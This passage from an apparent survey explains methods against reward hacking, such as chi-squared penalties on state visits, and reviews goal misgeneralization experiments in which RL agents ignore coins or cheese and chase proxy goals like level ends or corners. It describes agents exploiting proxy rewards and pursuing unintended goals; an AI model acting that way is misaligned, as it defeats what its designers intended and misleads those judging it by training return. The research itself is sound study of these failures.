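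Training with a penalty of this kind is called regularisation. Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the KL divergence, which grows more slowly when the agent does things that are rare under the base policy. A KL penalty towards random choice produces exactly the exponential rule used for the twelve routes, with a higher β corresponding to a weaker penalty. Success cannot exceed 0.28 at any strength of the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty does better here because it heavily penalises putting nearly all the probability on one route.

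The penalty usually compares the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation, but over a long episode, small differences in action can lead to very different places. If an agent passes a side door 50 times and enters it with a probability of 1 percent each time, it goes in during 39 percent of episodes. If the probability rises to 5 percent, it goes in during 92 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the policies visit each state. Their program can't calculate this penalty directly, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and uses that network's output to estimate the penalty.

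They tested the method with five training runs per setting. One environment was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The others were the highway, a simulated pandemic and a simulator of insulin treatment. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Tomatoes | Highway (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
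|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 2.35 | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 6.33 | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | 9.17 | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | 8.54 | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all four environments. With the chi-squared penalty on visits, they did better than the base policy in all four. In the highway and insulin environments, they came close to agents trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic environment they remained far behind. In the tomato grid they did better than agents trained on the true reward, which suggests that training on the true reward had not found the best policy there.

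These results are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward among several the researchers tried. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a value, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so an imperfect guess may be good enough.

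The base policy is the bigger limitation for navigation. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes reaches, and the penalty is heavy for those it reaches rarely. If a whole episode is treated as one choice, a policy that always does something the base policy does with probability p has a divergence of 1/p − 1. In the small maze, a randomly moving agent reached the exit in one episode out of 87, which gives a divergence of 86. When the corridors were lengthened to put the exit sixteen moves away, the rate fell to one in ten million, which gives a divergence of about ten million. Penalising divergence from random movement would then discourage the agent from reaching the exit at all. The designer needs a base policy that already reaches the exit fairly often, such as one that imitates human players. For distant goals, such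 a policy may be the hardest part of the method to supply.

A designer can also improve the proxy during training instead of holding the agent back. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that obtains a more accurate reward whenever their stopping rule would otherwise end training. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true objective if the corrections eventually become accurate enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also corrects a proxy with feedback and proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, but it may still earn much less true reward than the best available policy.

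## Why does an agent trained on a correct reward go to the wrong place?

An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn a proxy goal. The maze agent, for example, kept walking to the corner where the exit used to be. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

The experiments used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. The agents saw the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones. Each usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agents learned skills that worked in levels they had never seen, but they didn't always learn to pursue the goal they were rewarded for reaching.

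### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

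The reward was correct in both settings because the agent earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin. But in every training level, going to the coin earned the same reward as going to the right-hand end, so nothing in training favoured one over the other.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin must have had some effect on where they went. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no effect, with agents earning nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

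The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000. In a comment on an early account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the reader adamShimi put the new failure rate at about a third of the old one. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew, and suggested that these agents may have learned that running right was not enough but were not yet skilled enough to do anything better.

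Shah and colleagues tried a milder change, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that researchers outside these two teams had trained and published, and it ran past the coin in the same way. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that this agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed between training and testing.

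### Cheese in the corner

In another Procgen game, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner, and widened this region in steps from size 1 to size 16. The wider the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide. The agents probably did so because the cheese was still close to the corner. In a region five squares wide, it is on average only four squares away, ignoring walls, so an agent that heads for the corner first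 wastes little time.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent trained with a region of this size. They recorded which way it went in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They could predict its choice 82.4 percent of the time from only three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it.

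The agent's behavior is therefore more complicated than going to the corner. Mini and colleagues also found eleven groups of numbers in its neural network that tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze instead. The network represented the cheese's position and could use it to steer, but in some mazes the agent still went to the corner.

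### More keys than chests

The third game is a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key it found could open a chest. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all ten before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests still closed.

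The researchers describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. If so, the failure is mostly a delay. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a detour of a hundred steps lowers the value of the last chest by less than 10 percent. The agent lost much more reward in the episodes it spent trying to reach the keys in its own inventory.

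### Through the end wall

The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. Both goals lead to the same behaviour if the wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The agent's estimate of its future reward favored a different goal from the one it pursued. These agents have two parts, an actor and a critic, that share most of one neural network. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates the total reward the agent can expect from its current position. Training makes a move more likely if the rewards that follow it exceed the critic's estimate. The actor doesn't use that estimate when it chooses a move, so the moves and the estimate can favor different goals.

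In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell after the agent went through it. An actor that followed this estimate would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. In a separate check with 950 images from different stages of levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

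The training levels help explain both errors. Ten points were always a few steps away when the end wall appeared, so a critic that responded to the wall predicted the return as well as one that responded to the coin. The actor never had a chance to go past the wall, so training never penalised a tendency to do so. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an actor could make this error even if the critic had learned the correct values.

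Anyone who predicted the agent's behavior from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. This test covers only one game, but it is a reason not to treat an agent's value estimates as a record of its goal.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Agents can also fail in new levels because their skills stop working, which is called a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues produced one in CoinRun by changing the image contrast.

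Shah and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order it didn't know at first. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully past the obstacles and kept getting penalties, although it could observe its rewards. Its skill made its result worse, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

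It is easy to see the difference in these cases, but Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on an observer's impression. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes, which they write as τ. In one, the path comes from an "agent", something that heads for a goal. In the other, it comes from a "device", which has a fixed reaction to each thing it observes. The probability of the path under each explanation is

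p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), added up over all possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), added up over all possible devices d

Here η is the weight each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths.

Suppose a path goes eight squares north and then eight squares east across the open floor of a grid with 400 squares. One explanation is that an agent was heading for the square where the path ends, and went north first. Before anyone sees the path, that square has a 1 in 400 chance of being the goal. Allowing for random moves, and averaging over every possible rate of them, gives the path a probability of at least 1 in 5,100.

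A device in the grid world can see only the type of square in front of it, so on open floor it always moves in the same direction. It can produce this path only if at least eight of the sixteen moves are random. The probability of that is about 1 in 2.1 billion, so the agent explanation is at least 400,000 times better.

Langosco and colleagues made the same comparison for four types of path in a grid of this size. The two middle columns are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less likely. The last column is the probability that the path came from an agent.

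| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The last row simulates an agent that has memorised a single route. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it comes across that route. A sequence of 50 moves chosen at random from four directions has a negative log probability of 69.3, so the device explanation does about as well as chance here, and the agent explanation does slightly worse.

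The method classified all four types correctly, but the test was easy. The researchers generated the paths from rules, so the paths were perfect examples of each type, not the behaviour of trained agents. They acknowledge that the definition has limited practical use, because sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments. The list of goals in the grid world contained only single squares, so it had no entry for an agent like the one Mini and colleagues studied, which went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

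The comparison also can't distinguish the second row from the third, since the agent heads somewhere on purpose in both. Only the reward distinguishes them, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never specify how low the reward has to be.

Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that it could do the task well after a little extra training. An agent that goes to the corner because it can't recognise cheese elsewhere would have a capability failure. The agent with the eleven cheese-tracking groups probably meets this condition, because it often reached cheese outside the corner without any extra training.

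### Levels that separate two goals

In the original CoinRun training, no level gave the agent a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if a few levels do give it a reason. They sort levels by how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible return for the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. Exceptions include mazes where the only route to the corner passes over the cheese, because a mouse that heads for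 the corner gets the cheese anyway.

If two routes to the corner are equally short and only one passes over the cheese, the level counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that happens to take the one with the cheese loses no reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

Their first theorem covers training that gets close to the best policy without reaching it, as training usually does. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and does badly on the true goal after deployment.

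The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly everywhere and, by doing so, loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε, so training may stop at this policy. If a share β of the levels is distinguishing after deployment, the policy loses more than β × C on average.

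Suppose 1 percent of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and training may stop once the agent's return is within 0.01 of the best possible. After deployment, the cheese is always away from the corner.

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.799 | 0.70 |
| Go to the corner | 0.80 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |
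| Go to the cheese, less efficiently | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.789 | 0.69 |

The policy that goes to the corner has a training return only 0.007 below the best, so training may stop there, even though the policy never finds the cheese after deployment. The third policy always finds the cheese but takes slightly longer routes, which gives it a lower training return, so a designer choosing between these two by training return would pick the policy that goes to the corner.

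The condition that α is no greater than ε is conservative because it accounts for a possible loss of a whole point in each distinguishing level. The corner policy loses only 0.7 here, so it would still be allowed if 1.4 percent of mazes were distinguishing levels.

Training leaves much more room for an agent to learn the wrong goal when rewards are far away, because discounting makes them worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheese thirty moves away has a return of about 0.047. A mouse that ignores such cheese in one training maze out of five lowers its average return by only 0.009. Even a fairly large share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may therefore have little effect on training if the rewards in them are distant.

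The theorem shows that such a policy exists among those where training may stop, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model which of these acceptable policies an algorithm tends to reach. In CoinRun, 2 percent of distinguishing levels was enough to prevent most of the failures, but in their own mazes ordinary training could still fail with a small share of such levels. They also prove that no such policy is acceptable under a different training objective, based on the worst-case shortfall.

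All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. Those levels are rare and unusual, so a designer is most likely to have overlooked a mistake in the reward there.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

Researchers disagree about whether goal misgeneralization is a case of Goodhart's law. It is not if the measure is the reward, because Karwowski and colleagues state the law for a misspecified reward, and the reward for reaching the coin always matched what the designer wanted.

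Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrong reward. The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* calls competent but undesirable behaviour outer misalignment if it scores highly on the original reward, and inner misalignment if it scores poorly. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in cases of inner misalignment as underspecified rather than incorrect, because more than one goal is consistent with it.

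The breakdown also seems to have a different cause. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. In CoinRun, the end of the level stopped being a good guide to the coin because the researchers moved the coin, not because of the agent's training.

But the training return is also a measure, and designers use it to choose policies. They want a policy that finds the coin wherever it is. Among weak policies, a higher training return is a good sign of this, because an agent that can jump over obstacles will reach more coins in any position. Among the best policies, a coin-seeking policy and one that goes to the end of the level have the same training return, but only the first reliably gets the coin after it moves. Here selection does cause the measure to fail, because it leads designers to the policies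 where return no longer indicates the goal.

Several works take this broader view. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data, as an instance of Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* counts a limited set of training examples as a second source of misspecification, because the examples define the objective for only some possible inputs. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves mention prediction outside the observed sample as a form of extremal Goodhart.

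Vika (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, accepts part of each view. Vika discusses trained systems that search internally for ways to reach a goal, and classes a wrong goal in such a system as a robustness problem, since it can arise even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. But Vika argues that if the reward is taken as the true goal and the learned goal as its proxy, the mismatch can take any of the four Goodhart forms. A goal that is only a means to the reward corresponds to the causal form. Collecting keys fits this description, because it led to open chests only while there were chests left to open. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search internally, so applying Vika's classification to them is an analogy.

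The two views differ on whether further training helps. More optimisation can turn success into failure when the reward is wrong, so stopping early can help, but further training should help when the reward is right and some training levels are distinguishing. In the cheese example, the policy that goes to the corner is 0.007 below the best, so training that gets within 0.005 of the best rules it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a slight effect in this direction when they trained agents for much longer in one of their mazes. A designer who stopped training early as a precaution could therefore make goal misgeneralization more likely. If no training level is distinguishing, as in the original CoinRun experiment, the two goals stay tied however long training lasts.

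## What decides which proxy goal an agent learns?

When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. The outcome depends on details the designer may never have considered, such as how an image stores colours or which task the agent practised first.

### A yellow gem or a red line

The CoinRun and cheese agents followed a position instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where position gave no clue, because its goal, a yellow diagonal line, appeared in random places. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

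Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in this test. The program shrinks the game's image from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear completely in about half of the levels they sampled, while the gem disappeared in only a fifth, so the agent may have had only one object to choose from in many of the trials.

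The researchers built simpler mazes in which both objects stayed visible, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line, as if they were following shape.

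The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel goes to a green line, because in that channel it looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red channel does not detect the green line and goes to the gem. Both channels work in training, so which one an agent uses is arbitrary.

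By the same reasoning, agents that rely on the red channel should prefer the red line to the yellow gem, but few did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures were the cause, because their colours are uneven across the channels. When they made the backgrounds black, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. An agent's choice between a red and a green line then accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. But the channels do not explain everything. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which shows up in only one channel. They split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not say why.

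Some seeds also produced unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trains a single agent cannot tell from its training return whether it is typical.

### Preferences across 276 pairings

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects its later choices. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. They trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on one goal. They then trained 96 copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, each on a red or black goal.

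Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. The agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score, V, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

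A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The researchers fitted an agent's scores to three quarters of its pairings and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73 percent of held-out choices. This average also covers 190 agents from a later part of the study, most of which had trained with a second object that did not affect the reward. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, meaning that a single ranking predicted most of an agent's choices.

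Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the least. But the balance depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept going to blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger in the second stage, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross became more attracted to red, but ended up much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red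 cross. The order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten changing numbers, w.

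1. Each object has a value, v = φ · Sw. The list φ marks which colour and shape the object has. The table S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
2. The values determine the choice. The probability of reaching object A rather than B is exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
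3. To simulate a training stage, the program adjusts w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second term keeps p from rising all the way to 1.
4. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.
5. The program repeats the simulation for all 298 agents and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w until the predicted choices fit the observed ones as well as possible. These settings amount to 57 numbers, which all the agents share.

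With one object in the maze, a stage settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches its goal 81 percent of the time. The fitted settings give these values for three features:

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
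| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

An untrained agent values a red cross at −1.38, so training has to add 2.82 to reach the target, and most of this increase goes to the cross shape. An agent first trained on a red diamond already values red, so it values a red cross at −0.04. The second stage then adds only 1.47, and the value of the cross shape ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63. Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

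The table also wrongly gives red and diamond similar values after training on a red diamond, when the real agent strongly preferred red. Across all agents, the model picked the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairings with a clear preference. This fell to 79.03 percent when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest, probably because doing so added pairings where the agent seldom reached anything.

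A version of the model that used only the last training goal scored 77.28 and 71.69 percent on the same two measures. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 87.10 and 78.58 percent, almost as high as the full model. Including the earlier goal therefore improves the scores a great deal, but adding the order makes little further difference on average.

These percentages come from the agents used to fit the model, but the model's error hardly rose when the researchers predicted agents they had left out. They trained each agent with only one seed, which is a bigger concern. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference, averages over many agents are more reliable than results for individual agents.

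### Why colour in one maze and shape in another?

Brown and Young attribute shape's strong influence to their convolutional network, a common design that scans an image with small filters. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which found that networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection grouped objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed.

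The network's design cannot be the whole explanation, because other convolutional networks favour colour. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues trained an agent to walk up to the object that a word named. They always paired one made-up word with a black pencil, then used that word in a room with, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the object with the matching colour, while one that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words tended to choose the object with the matching shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that Ritter and colleagues found a shape bias because ImageNet has many more shape-based categories than colour-based ones.

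Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and all three relied almost entirely on colour. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour was easier than shape to recover from a network's internal activity when both predicted the label.

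A feature's influence also depends on how easily the network can detect it, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls availability. For example, bird classifiers relied less on the background when the researchers made it smaller or removed its colour. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, an object took up between one and four pixels, which leaves little room for a recognisable shape, whereas Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square.

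This difference may explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's objects were also large enough to have visible shapes, and the colour channels still mattered. None of these experiments tested this directly by changing only the size of the objects. The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses, rings and pluses have more influence than any colour, but diamonds have less than red or blue.

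### Simple goals first

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by arguing that far more settings of a network's weights solve the task through colour than through shape, so training is more likely to arrive at a setting that uses colour. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies this idea to goals. Going to the end of a CoinRun level is simpler than picking up the coin and then going to the end, so it probably places fewer constraints on the weights. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

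Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, connect simplicity with order. They analyse an idealised learner that weighs policies by their performance and complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, it favours the policies with the lowest value of

n × G + λ × log n

where n is the number of episodes the learner has experienced and G is the policy's regret, or how far its average return falls short of the best possible. λ measures complexity, roughly how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to work. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner starts with simple policies and moves to more complex ones that perform better.

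Suppose going to the usual corner has a regret of 0.02 and a complexity of 10, while going to the cheese has no regret and a complexity of 30. The learner switches to the cheese after about 9,100 episodes. If the cheese is rarely away from the corner and going to the corner has a regret of only 0.002, the switch takes about 117,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, neither policy has any regret, and the learner favours the simpler one however long it trains.

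Elliott and colleagues found such stages in ordinary training on a small grid, where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose. The corner was a temporary proxy goal, which the agent gave up because enough levels penalised it.

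### Pulls towards cheese and corner in one network

An agent may also keep an earlier tendency alongside a later one. Mini and colleagues found signs of this in their maze network, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They ran it on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in activity about halfway through the network. Subtracting this difference while the agent was choosing a move made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

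They calculated a second difference by comparing a maze with a copy in which the agent could get farther into the top right corner. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner. Both edits also worked when applied together, which suggests that the network has at least partly separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner. But neither edit worked in reverse. Adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

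It is hard to tell whether these edits change the agent's goal or only what it detects. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the agent may have ignored the cheese because its network no longer represented the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues also tested the eleven channels (grids of activity inside the network) that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also something else. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit to the channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese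 too.

A later analysis of the same network traced part of the error to individual channels near the output. In training mazes, when one of these channels was highly active, the path to the cheese almost always led up, and the agent went up. With the cheese outside its usual region, the agent still went up in 95 percent of the mazes where this channel was highly active, but that was usually the wrong way. Altering the channel's values raised the success rate from 40 to 52 percent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner.

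None of this explains why training made the agent tend towards the corner, because the researchers studied a network that had already been trained. Mini and colleagues briefly tested the behaviour of related networks, trained with cheese in corner regions of different sizes. In all thirteen networks with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese the farther the cheese was from the corner. The tendency therefore occurs in more than one network, but the researchers mapped the cheese-tracking channels in only one, and a copy trained with another seed might use different channels.

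## Why do agents fail on goals farther away than those they trained on?

The mouse in the cheese mazes had to work out its goal from its training rewards. Many navigation agents are instead given the goal as an input, such as coordinates or a picture of the place to reach. Their policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it chooses each action based on both the current observation and the goal, so one network can navigate to many places. These agents still often fail when the goal is farther away than those they trained on.

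Training goals for such agents are easy to produce because the program can treat any place that a recorded episode reached as that episode's goal, as in hindsight experience replay. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes this relabelling as a way to make sparse rewards denser. The agent can then imitate the recorded actions or use reinforcement learning to estimate which actions bring it closer to the goal. Often it learns offline, only from a fixed set of recordings. If the recordings are short, every training goal is close, and the agent can reach distant goals only by combining what it learned from separate recordings.

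### What distance does by itself

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.605 at a distance of 50 steps and 0.0066 at 500 steps. The agent chooses its moves by comparing such values. Moving one step closer raises the value by 0.0061 when the goal is 50 steps away, but by only 0.000066 when it is 500 steps away. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.001 could identify the better move at 50 steps but not at 500, although a perfect learner could do so at both distances.

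Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied one way to strengthen this signal, which is to treat every k steps as a single step when estimating values. In their setting the agent loses 1 per step until it arrives. If s′ is a place Δ steps closer to a goal that is d steps away, its advantage over the agent's current position is

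A = γ^((d − Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ)

Suppose state s′ is 25 steps closer to the goal than the current state, and the discount factor is 0.99. For a goal 500 steps away, the advantage of s′ is 0.19 with single steps and 1.9 with steps grouped five at a time (k = 5). For a goal 50 steps away, the same grouping shrinks the advantage from 17.3 to 4.7. The best k grows in proportion to the distance, so no single value suits every goal. In a maze with a rolling ball, single-step estimates lost almost all correlation with real progress as the goal got farther away. At twice the distance where this happened, estimates with k = 8 still had a correlation of about 0.5.

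More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many of the methods levelled off well below the best possible performance. Techniques that shortened the horizon helped substantially.

Small chances of failure also add up over a long route, even for an agent that pursues the right goal throughout and is as good at the last leg as at the first. If it succeeds at each leg 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes ten legs 60 percent of the time, twenty legs 36 percent and forty legs 13 percent.

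### Acting towards a goal as towards a waypoint

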